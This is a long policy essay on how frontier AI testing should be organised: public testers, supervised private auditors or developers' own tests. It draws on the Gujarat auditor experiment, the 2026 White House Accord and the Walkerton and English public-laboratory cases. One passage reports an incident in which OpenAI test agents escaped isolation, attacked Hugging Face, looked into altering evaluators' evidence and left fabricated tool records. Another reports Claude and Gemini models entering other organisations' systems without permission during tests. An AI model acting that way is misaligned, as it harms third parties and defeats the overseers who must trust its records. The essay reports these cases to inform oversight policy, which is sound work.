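The best evidence on who should pick and pay an auditor comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state's pollution board.

Plants, auditors and the board all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, despite strict formal safeguards. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors often skipped measurements.

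Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the board. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants into the new system for two years and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
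- The auditor got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, instead of payment from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

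The old system was as bad as people thought. Its auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the dust and droplets in a plant's smoke, but the re-checks found 59% of plants over the limit. Auditors reported 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range.

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors joining.

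Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the board punished polluters. It warned a plant of closure or cut off its utilities more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was under one and a half times the limit.

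A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors' reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant can bribe its assigned auditor if nobody re-checks the readings, and even with re-checks, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency if plants choose who audits them. The study also lasted only two years, and re-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

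In both systems, about 30% of the plants filed no audit in the first year, even though they could be closed for it. In the old system, these plants appear to have included some of the dirtiest. Failure to file would probably be more common with a voluntary AI clearinghouse that had no such penalty.

### What AI testing has and lacks

AI testing has the same conflict of interest, but in one respect it is easier to re-check, because a second tester can examine exactly the same model. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, so two honest readings can differ. If a second AI tester gets the model to break into a network that the first tester said was beyond it, it is hard to dispute that the first tester was wrong.

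Most of the other differences make AI harder to test. Gujarat had a legal limit for every pollutant and standard instruments to measure it. No comparable limit exists for how much a model may help an amateur chemist, and test results depend on how hard the testers try. If a re-check also produces a low score, either the model is safe or both testers did poor work.

AI testing would also be much smaller in scale than auditing in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year. With 24 frontier models a year, as in the earlier staffing estimate, there would be only 24 audits across all testers. If the supervisor repeats 20% of audits, a tester that does four careless ones has a 41% chance of avoiding every re-check (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). To cut that chance to 6%, the supervisor would have to repeat half of all audits.

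Random assignment is also less efficient when auditors have a lot to learn about each client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases, such as when they audit a company's accounts. That seems right for AI, where a tester needs time to set up secure access and learn a developer's systems. A tester could stay with one developer for two or three years, as long as the developer couldn't dismiss it.

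Gujarat also had an active regulator, which had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. The worst polluters expected a penalty, so truthful reports gave them a reason to clean up. Accurate AI tests would probably achieve less in a country where no authority could act on the results.

### The White House Accord

The United States is adopting outside auditors without most of these features. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (through its AI company, xAI) signed it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the companies had agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and board scrutiny. The White House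 was considering whether to make the agreement legally binding.

The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company then agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have had an independent committee of its board review compliance.

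*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the deadline for auditors applies only to hiring them, not to finishing an audit. The controls are supposed to monitor "critical areas" that nobody has defined, and the Accord has no clear penalties. The task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. None of the dated commitments requires a company to show its audit to the government or the public.

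| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | White House Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Who repeats the tests | Nobody, in practice | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody so far |
| What happens to a bad auditor | Loss of certification, on paper | Lower pay, and possible loss of certification | Nothing announced |

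The Accord looks like Gujarat's old system with fewer rules. Gujarat certified its auditors, rotated them and threatened to strike them off, yet almost a third of their readings were false. AI companies may choose better auditors than textile plants did, because the whole industry is watching and large audit firms have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more where a few firms dominate the market, but add that it hasn't kept reporting reliable in the United States when oversight was missing.

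The EU has gone a little further on access. Its Code of Practice says developers whose models could pose systemic risks should let external evaluators test those models free of charge, according to Fortune (2026). That removes one cost for independent testers, but someone still has to pay for their time.

### Scale's chemistry benchmark

DualChem, the set of chemistry tasks that Scale AI made with CAISSI, is the closest thing to a working example of the division of labour. The partnership grew out of Scale's contact with the centre in its early days, and the two announced it in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject, Scale's experts put together 600 questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Most are realistic questions whose answers have both good and bad uses, such as how to carry out a synthesis, because earlier tests had focused on openly harmful requests.

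Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They answered about half correctly, and the best scored about 67%, FedScoop reported. More worryingly, the models usually answered even when they had identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Researchers had expected them to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

Scale's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) presents this arrangement as a model for national testing. Government agencies would choose which risks to test for and interpret the results, private evaluators would build and run the tests, and developers would provide early access. Scale says this could start immediately, without new laws or agencies. Scale also wants the United States to be able to evaluate a new Chinese model within days.

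The argument for speed has some merit, because a company that has already built one benchmark can reuse its staff and methods for the next. But DualChem came out 20 months after the partnership began, which is not especially quick. A fixed set of questions is also easier to contract out than other kinds of tests.

Scale has an interest in the outcome, because it would sell the tests. It also works for the leading developers, and in 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company. The questions in DualChem may still be excellent, but if a Scale evaluation cleared a Meta model for release, the government would want somebody else to check it.

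### How much skill the supervisor needs

The main objection to private testing is that a supervisor without its own expertise can't spot poor work. Gujarat's pollution board knew that the audits were generally unreliable and had stopped reading them closely, but it couldn't tell which ones were false until somebody repeated the measurements. A supervisor that relies on its contractors may also learn of a failure late, as happened when Immensa, a private laboratory, wrongly told tens of thousands of people in Britain that they didn't have COVID-19.

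Supporters of private testing can reply that the supervisor doesn't have to do the re-checks itself. In the experiment, independent engineering colleges did them, and the board only had to compare two numbers. An AI supervisor could similarly pay a second private tester to repeat some of the first one's work. A good second tester would catch a lazy first one, but the re-checks wouldn't help much if every tester used the same weak methods or hoped to work for the same six developers.

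Secret tests could catch that as well. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract, proposed by Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A government could take an open-weight model, train it to have a hidden ability that is a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one, and give it to every licensed tester. Testers that missed the ability would have to improve or lose their licences. But making a convincing test model takes compute and researchers who know at least as much about hidden abilities as the testers do.

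The earlier estimate of 96 full-time testers assumed four threats to test for in each model. If private firms took over three of them and the government kept the one that involves the most secret information, the government would need roughly 24 testers. If it also repeated 20% of the private tests with the same effort, it would need about 14 more, or 36 more if it repeated half.

A government that mostly relied on private testers would therefore still need about 40 to 60 of its own testers, compared with 96 if it did everything itself. It would also need people to set outcomes, accredit firms and build the traps. Paying outside bodies for the re-checks would reduce the number of public testers to about 24, but the government would then depend on the same small pool of experts.

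Re-checks might take less work than the original tests, since the second team can start from the first team's prompts and tools. But that also makes them more likely to miss what the first team missed. The supervisor's staff would also have to run some full tests from scratch to keep up with the methods, because someone who has only read reports for two years will struggle to tell when a tester is no longer making a serious effort.

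## The case against a standing public body

Even if private firms did most of the testing, the government would need a few dozen testers of its own to check their work. Sceptics object that developers already do the testing, that government is too slow, that weak tests give people false reassurance, and that access to the strongest models gives the state dangerous power.

Most of these critics, however, were arguing against mandatory approval of new models, and some would keep a public team for voluntary tests. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) proposes letting companies choose to show their most novel models to the US centre, partly to head off stricter rules. The critics' arguments would therefore have to be extended to count against a standing public body.

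### Developers already test their own systems

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not yet release its new model, Mythos, to the public, because its own tests had shown that the model could find and exploit security flaws across the digital economy. It gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so that they could improve their defences. No law required this. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI development should work this way. He says that companies know their own models best, and that their reputation and sales suffer if they get safety wrong. In his view, lawsuits add to the pressure and show which capabilities or design choices hurt people. Industry standards can grow out of those cases, although Lyons admits that this is slower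 and messier than licensing.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science council, takes a similar view. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). "I think this is becoming a panic," he said of fears about AI (CBS News, 2026, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

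If Lyons and Sacks are right, government testers would mostly repeat the developer's work, later and with less knowledge. But the sceptics disagree about how strong liability should be. Depp, in *Certified Uncertain*, an essay for the Committee for Justice, opposes strict liability for AI, under which a developer would pay for harm even if nobody proved negligence. He cites a study of medical-device makers by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that companies introduced fewer new products in years when they were being sued, but that the lawsuits also led them to develop safer devices. Liability therefore does seem to change what companies do, but only after somebody has sued. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would protect developers who submitted to private certification from lawsuits over customers' misuse, which would weaken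 the pressure Lyons relies on.

Public testers have also found problems that developers had not fixed. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, according to the think tank CEPA. Developers' own tests have sometimes caused damage. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* recounts that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and that Google revealed Gemini had hacked three companies. Moving the tests into government wouldn't remove this danger, since AISI and other bodies announced serious failures to contain AI agents in 2026, as LawAI also reported.

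Another concern is motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race while it prepares to sell shares to the public.

The GPT-5 result doesn't settle the argument, because OpenAI might have found some of those flaws without help. A better test would be for the developer and the public team to examine the same version of a model separately and then compare the flaws they found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, from the number of marked animals that turn up in a second catch.

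Suppose the developer finds 20 flaws, the public team finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25. The public team has added only three flaws and an estimated two remain undiscovered, so Lyons has a good case. If only three flaws are on both lists, the estimate rises to 100, of which the two teams together have found 32. Both teams are then needed, and probably others too. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Some flaws are easier to find than others, so the real totals would probably be higher.

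### Government is too slow

Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* quotes Daniel Castro, who leads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, on the US centre's new testing agreements. Castro warned that oversight before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". A slow tester could delay launches, as Castro fears, but a bigger problem for a permanent body is that it could fall so far behind that its results would be useless.

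A government has to hire testers in a job market where AI companies pay far more, and then buy computers for them under its purchasing rules. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that the companies are drawing away so many professors and students that society may lose the expertise to govern what they build. Depp adds the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that much useful knowledge doesn't exist until people act in particular circumstances. Nobody can list in advance every way a hospital or a bank will connect a model to its own data and tools. Rival companies also discover new safety methods by trying different designs, so a government that writes today's best method into a rule may require an outdated one a year later.

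The sceptics' argument about delay is fairly weak at present. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. AISI published its evaluation of Mythos within a week. It had hired people from Google DeepMind and other leading companies, which also helped it win the companies' trust.

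Other governments may find it hard to copy AISI's success. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that it succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and top talent. Many agencies have none of those, and Bradley himself is now founding an AI start-up in San Francisco. But contractors may not solve the problem either. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, which affects every tester.

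Staff turnover, the time from access to a usable result, and the cost of each evaluation would show who is right, especially if a private tester examined the same models. Hayek's point is harder to test, and it probably counts most against a public body that tries to cover every use of AI. It is weaker against a team that looks for a few catastrophic abilities, because whether a model can help make a pathogen depends much less on how a particular user, such as a hospital, sets it up.

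### A weak test may be worse than no test

Lyons argues that a government certificate of safety for an AI model would give "at most a false sense of security". A drug's chemical properties are fixed, so its risks can be measured within limits, but a language model can receive an almost endless range of inputs. If developers can't predict or eliminate their own models' false statements, he doubts that a government can certify a model as safe.

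Depp's main example is the test in July 2026 that ended with OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI had given hacking tasks to tens of thousands of agents that were supposedly isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software repository, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some looked into changing the evidence that evaluators would inspect. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that investigated afterwards, found fabricated records of tool use in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

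The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in donated computing credits. But they couldn't examine the main model directly, parts of the record were missing, and they had to rely on other AI agents, some of them unreliable, to read the transcripts. Their conclusions were preliminary. A government that reported no problems after less work than this might well be wrong.

A certificate can also weaken people's legal protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device before sale blocked patients' claims over its approved design and labelling. Depp fears that approval of AI models could have a similar effect, and that jurors might treat a certificate as a guarantee.

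A test does more harm than good only if it is poor and people trust it. Suppose a test catches a share *s* of dangerous models and prevents all the damage they would have done. Suppose also that developers and customers become less careful with models that pass, which increases the damage from each dangerous model that passes by a share *r*. The test does net harm if (1 − *s*)(1 + *r*) > 1, or equivalently if *r* > *s* ÷ (1 − *s*).

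| Dangerous models the test catches | Extra damage from each missed model that would make the test harmful overall |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | More than 25% |
| 50% | More than 100% |
| 80% | More than 400% |

False reassurance is therefore a serious objection if a test catches one dangerous model in five, but a weak one if it catches four in five. The calculation leaves out the cost of testing and the harm from wrongly blocking a safe model.

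Depp calls testing and independent investigation essential, but he objects to turning the result into permission to sell. A public body can avoid much of the problem by reporting the flaws it finds and never declaring a model safe, which is roughly what AISI does. Congress could also follow Depp's advice not to make a federal evaluation an automatic defence in court. Leaving the tests to developers wouldn't remove the problem, because a company can advertise its own clean results, or those of an auditor it hired under the White House Accord.

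Secrecy makes false reassurance more likely. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised the White House's evaluations because they are by invitation only and their results are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell what a government "green light" covers. Publishing more would help, though the government can't publish everything about a weapons test.

A government could measure *s* by planting hidden abilities in test models, as it might to check private testers. Researchers would have to estimate *r* by observing what happens after a clean result, for example whether developers cut their own testing or customers give the model access to more of their systems.

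### Access gives the state power

A public team that measures AI hacking skill may use a helpful-only model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests. That model is also a hacking tool, and the government may be tempted to give it to spies or police. Officials could also use reviews to pressure developers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that a government with coercive powers could hold models "hostage for political concessions", for example by asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. The order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing, but Depp warns that a voluntary test can later become a convenient checkpoint.

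LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* warns of a larger danger. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse illegal orders, which limits what a president can do. Replacing them with obedient AI systems would remove that limit. This argument concerns how governments use AI, and it bears on testing only if officials can take models from the testers and put them to other uses.

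The US government has already used power over models without a well-defined process. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. A testing body with published procedures might restrain officials more than informal appeals to a minister do. Lawmakers could also forbid testers from passing models to other agencies and require logs that a court or committee can inspect.

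The James Madison Institute accepts voluntary testing by the US centre, since a body that can't block a model has little leverage. But such a body also can't stop a dangerous release. The best evidence of abuse would be officials using test access for another purpose, or treating two companies differently despite similar test results.

### Companies may shape the tester

The economist George Stigler argued that industries often "acquire" their regulators, which then work largely for the industry's benefit. A public AI tester is exposed to this risk if it needs companies' consent to see their models and hires staff who may later want jobs at those companies. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported concern that OpenAI and Anthropic were building "cosier relationships with testing bodies". PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the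 alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that former government evaluators were among those who thought the two companies wanted to set the terms of their own safety rules.

Private testers are also tempted to please developers, and often depend on them for fees. A legal right of access, such as the EU has, reduces a public tester's need to please them. It would be a bad sign if a tester's reports became milder as it grew closer to a company, or if companies withdrew access after a harsh report.

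Sacks uses "regulatory capture" differently, to mean that large companies seek rules that smaller rivals can't afford. He first made the charge against Anthropic in October 2025, over its part in state AI laws, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. On 30 November 2026 he made it against the federal legislation that Amodei had just outlined, which included a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next. He was not attacking a public testing body but objecting that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", as quoted by VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

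Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. An audit costing $2 million a year would take 0.004% of revenue at a company with $50 billion, but a fifth at a start-up with $10 million. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks also objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, about a hundredth of the figure he gave for leading models. In October he had written that some ideas in a bill Anthropic drafted "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Much of his objection is therefore about which companies the rules should cover.

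Public testing partly answers his objection, because taxpayers, rather than small developers, pay for the tests. It can also cover open-weight models, which matters because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates worry about small models too. Settling the rest of the dispute would require measuring what the rules cost small firms and whether fewer start-ups enter the market.

### Where the three positions part

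Nearly everyone in this dispute wants somebody to test frontier models. Whether the government should do it, supervise private testers or leave it to developers depends mostly on four questions:

- Does a public tester stay independent of the companies it tests and of the politicians in charge of it? If it doesn't, it loses its main advantage over a private tester.
- Can it keep up with the technology at a bearable cost? If it can't, the government should buy most of its tests and employ only enough experts to check them.
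- Do emergencies need staff, computers and access that a government can't hire on the day? If they do, a government has a reason to keep a team even where developers test their own models well.
- Can a country rely on others? CEPA reports that governments don't want to depend on companies' claims or on classified American assessments, and Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have all set up institutes since 2024. But if every country runs its own tests, developers may face a patchwork of overlapping demands, and a small country may pay for results that an ally would have shared.

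## What happened when public health laboratories were sold or replaced by contractors

Governments faced similar questions about laboratories long before they faced them about AI. Between 1972 and 2003, public bodies in Canada, England and the United States gave up laboratories they had run for decades. Ontario stopped testing towns' drinking water, England broke up a national network of disease laboratories, and the University of Toronto and the state of Michigan sold vaccine makers. A disaster or a shortage followed in every case, sometimes decades later. Asking what would probably have happened without each change helps show how much it was to blame.

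### Walkerton's drinking water

Until 1996, 17 Ontario government laboratories tested drinking water for towns. Walkerton, a town of 4,800, sent its samples to the one in Palmerston for free. The local public health agency received every result, according to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of the Public Health Authorities*. If the water was unsafe, the agency could tell residents to boil it. A provincial guideline set out who should report bad results to whom, but it wasn't law.

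The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Failure to Enact a Notification Regulation* describes how Ontario stopped testing towns' drinking water. The environment ministry began charging for its tests in 1993, and private laboratories then complained that it was competing with them. After 16 months, only Sudbury had switched to a private laboratory. In 1995 officials recommended that the ministry withdraw from routine testing over two or three years. The government that took office that June made the change part of its budget cuts and gave towns about two months' notice.

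Bern Schnyder, who directed the ministry's laboratory branch, had warned in 1994 that it would need more staff to regulate and monitor private laboratories, but it added none. A private water laboratory did not need a licence, accreditation or scientists on its staff. It also had no legal duty to report bad results to the authorities, although Ontario already required medical laboratories to report certain infections within 24 hours.

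Officials soon noticed that warnings weren't getting through. In January 1997 John Tooley, a supervisor at the environment ministry, wrote that the number of bad results reported to the ministry had "dropped dramatically since our labs do not do the analyses". A ministry lawyer doubted that a new reporting rule was "even a starter" with a government that wanted fewer regulations. That August the health minister asked the environment minister to change the law, or at least give an assurance that health officials would be told of bad results immediately. The environment minister replied that the guideline already dealt with the problem.

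The private laboratory that Walkerton hired in 1996, G.A.P. EnviroMicrobial Services, chose to follow the guideline. Its president had been a microbiologist at a ministry laboratory until the ministry closed it. In April 2000, G.A.P. stopped routine water testing because of competitive pressure to cut costs. The town's water utility then switched to A&L Canada Laboratories, a mainly agricultural laboratory that had no microbiologist and had never tested another town's water for bacteria.

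The outbreak began a few weeks later. O'Connor (2002) reconstructed it in *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* after hearing 114 witnesses. The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Events in Walkerton in May 2000* gives the times of the laboratory's faxes.

| May 2000 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 8–12 | Walkerton gets 134 mm of rain. On or shortly after 12 May, bacteria from farm manure enter Well 5, the town's main source of water that week. |
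| 13–14 | Frank Koebel, the utility's foreman, checks Well 5 without measuring the chlorine in the water and writes down invented readings. |
| 15 | Utility staff take water samples. They also start up Well 7, which has no chlorinator, and Well 5 shuts down at 1:15 p.m. |
| 16 | A&L receives the samples. |
| 17 | A&L phones the utility's general manager, Stan Koebel, and faxes him results at 9:14 a.m. and 2:37 p.m. They show gross contamination with *E. coli*. A&L tells nobody else. |
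| 18 | Two children go into hospital with bloody diarrhoea, and about 20 miss school. |
| 19 | The health unit begins to investigate and asks Stan Koebel about the water. He says it is "okay". |
| 20 | A child's stool sample points to a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. Koebel still doesn't mention the results from 17 May. |
| 21 | The hospital confirms the strain. At 1:30 p.m. the health unit tells residents to boil their water. |
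| 22 | The first patient dies. Koebel gives A&L's results to the environment ministry. |
| 23 | The health unit learns of those results, six days after A&L reported them to the utility. A second patient dies. |
| 24 | Two more patients die. |

In all, seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill.

O'Connor, the judge who led the inquiry, estimated that if A&L had told the ministry or the health unit on 17 May, residents would have been warned by 19 May at the latest. By his estimate, that would probably have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses, or 13% to 17% of the total, but very probably none of the deaths. A warning on 18 May would probably have prevented 400 to 500 illnesses and possibly one death.

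The estimates are low because most victims drank the water between 13 and 16 May. The laboratory tests took at least 24 hours, so even an immediate report on 17 May would have come too late for them. Continuous monitors for chlorine and cloudiness at Well 5 would have prevented the outbreak by sounding an alarm, and daily chlorine measurements would very likely have made it much smaller. The town owned the utility, and the utility's staff had been inventing chlorine readings for more than 20 years. The ministry's inspectors should have caught this, and O'Connor found that budget cuts had made them less likely to do so.

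A&L did the tests properly and got accurate results. Its manager didn't know about the guideline, and he testified that he would have told only his client even if he had known. Some other private laboratories knew about the guideline and deliberately ignored it. The international standard for accrediting laboratories required them to protect clients' confidential information, and they thought only a law could override that requirement. Accreditation alone would therefore not have solved the problem, and may have given some laboratories a reason to stay silent.

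O'Connor declined to judge the decision to privatise testing. He blamed the government for not requiring laboratories to report bad results directly to the authorities, and attributed this partly to its "distaste for regulation". The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of Laboratories* later concluded that Ontario did not need to reverse the privatisation to ensure safety, as long as it licensed, accredited and supervised the laboratories. Probe International's *Written Submissions Regarding Part I of the Walkerton Inquiry* (2001), which favoured private water utilities, had argued that private laboratories did not cause the tragedy.

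The evidence supports that conclusion, but the way Ontario privatised testing was part of the problem. Officials thought compulsory accreditation would take at least a year or two to introduce, but the province allowed only two months for the change. A slower withdrawal might also have left time to require private laboratories to report contamination. If the Palmerston laboratory had still tested Walkerton's water, the health unit would probably have heard of the contamination in time to issue the warning by 19 May. A private laboratory with a legal duty to report would have alerted the health unit about as quickly.

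Ontario introduced that duty in August 2000, three months after the outbreak. It now licenses drinking-water laboratories and inspects them twice a year, according to the Government of Ontario's *2025 Minister’s Annual Report on Drinking Water* (2025). In 2024–25, 99.9% of more than 500,000 test results from municipal systems met the province's standards, as the Government of Ontario's *2024–2025 Chief Drinking Water Inspector annual report* shows. That figure measures the water rather than the laboratories, but it suggests that Ontario could have safe municipal water without returning to government testing. However, the province's auditor general found significant weaknesses in the protection of the nearly 20% of residents who use non-municipal systems, according to *Anniversary of Walkerton Tragedy Reminder of Ongoing Risks to Drinking Water* (2025), a notice from the environmental law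 group CELA.

The inquiry also wanted the environment ministry to keep doing some tests that it could have contracted out, because an inspector needs "a solid understanding of what is being inspected". Witnesses had told O'Connor that the ministry's laboratory expertise and equipment had been deteriorating for 10 to 15 years. This supports the earlier argument that a government that relies on private testers still needs some testers of its own.

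### England's Public Health Laboratory Service

England's laboratories stayed in public hands, but much of the network disappeared. In 1938 the government linked laboratories across England and Wales into an emergency service because it feared germ warfare and outbreaks of disease if people had to leave the cities. *The Struggles That Led to the Unwise Demise of the Public Health* (Lancaster, Roderick and Pollock, 2025) explains that local medical officers used the service so much for routine work that the government kept it after the Second World War as the Public Health Laboratory Service (PHLS). By 1955 the PHLS had about 1,000 staff (Science Museum Group, *Public Health Laboratory Service 1946*).

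In the 1970s and 1980s the PHLS had a central laboratory in Colindale, north London, and about 52 others around the country, all but two of which it ran jointly with National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. These local laboratories tested patients' samples, as around 300 ordinary hospital laboratories did, but they also sent their data to the national centre. If one patient in each of five towns caught the same rare strain of salmonella, the centre could spot an outbreak even though each hospital had seen only one case. The local laboratories also helped councils and health authorities with public health work, and some were national specialists in particular germs.

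Lancaster and colleagues used government archives and accounts to trace what went wrong at the Public Health Laboratory Service (PHLS). Hospital budgets rose with inflation each year, but its grant didn't. In the 1980s officials tried to transfer its local laboratories to the NHS. The PHLS prevented this by arguing that hospitals would put their own patients ahead of public health.

In the 1990s the government created an internal market, in which parts of the NHS bought services from one another. The share of the PHLS's income that came from contracts and charges rose from 14% in 1991/92 to 54% in 2001/02. This suited patient testing better than outbreak detection, because a hospital will pay for a test that helps treat its patient but has little reason to pay for finding an outbreak that mostly affects other towns.

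The PHLS also had weaknesses. A review in 1999 found that it had forecast deficits of £679,000 and £900,000 in the same month, and of more than £1 million five months later. The PHLS blamed hospitals that signed their contracts late or not at all. Some NHS microbiologists resented it, and its own laboratory scientists and epidemiologists often didn't get on. Its government funding rose from £59.6 million in 1997–98 to £67.2 million in 2002–03, before adjusting for inflation, according to Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament.

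In January 2002 Liam Donaldson, the government's chief medical officer, published a strategy that would abolish the Public Health Laboratory Service (PHLS). A new Health Protection Agency would deal with infections as well as chemical and radiation hazards. Ministers said the agency would be a specialist body, so it would take over the reference laboratories, and the NHS would take over those that did general clinical tests (Hansard, 2002). The chair and the director of the PHLS learned of the plan less than a week before the public did.

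Donaldson later said that finance officials thought the PHLS had won funding increases too easily. Lancaster and colleagues doubt this because, according to the accounts, government grants made up only 40% of its revenue by the end. They think it more likely that officials found it too difficult to run a public health service through contracts. This explanation is an inference, and they are plainly critical of market reforms, but they give good evidence that the government never properly reviewed or consulted on the break-up.

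The Scientist's *New agency could be bad for health* reported at the time that most experts thought the existing arrangements less than ideal, but many feared the government was moving too fast. The microbiologist Hugh Pennington told a parliamentary committee that hospital managers would neglect surveillance in favour of their own patients. But Hazel Blears, a health minister, told Parliament that the laboratories would move with enough resources to sustain their output (Hansard, 2002).

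The change took effect in April 2003. The new agency kept the Colindale laboratory, the national surveillance centre, most of the reference laboratories and the regional laboratories. By December it had also set up nine regional and 36 other health protection teams, according to Hansard (2003). The new teams were a gain, and England kept most of its specialist knowledge.

Hospitals took over 32 of the Public Health Laboratory Service's 46 local laboratories. The government protected their funding only until April 2005, after which public health work had to compete with other local priorities. The Health Protection Agency had to buy that work from laboratories it didn't manage. Its network, including hospital laboratories under contract, shrank from 44 laboratories in 2007 to 22 in 2012. Its successor, Public Health England, managed only eight laboratories.

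A government review in 2006 found that the local bodies paying for the tests had no obvious accountability for public health. In 2020 a group of senior microbiologists concluded that hospitals had focused on local patients, as critics had predicted, and that the country had lost surge capacity, the ability to do far more work than usual at short notice. Their careers may colour that judgement, since Duerden, the first author, had been chief executive of the PHLS in its last year.

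It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway. The PHLS was already struggling with its contracts, and the cuts after the 2008 financial crisis would probably have hit it too. According to evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), local outbreak management changed most with the move to Public Health England in 2012, rather than with the break-up of 2003. If the government had kept the network and paid for its public health work directly, England would probably have had clearer lines of command and more laboratories when COVID-19 arrived, though it is impossible to say how many more.

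The loss also went unnoticed for years. Lancaster and colleagues note that nobody identified a shortage of laboratory capacity during SARS in 2003 or swine flu in 2009, presumably because those outbreaks were fairly small in England. A government that cuts emergency capacity may therefore see no harm for nearly 20 years.

### Connaught Laboratories and the vaccines of 2020

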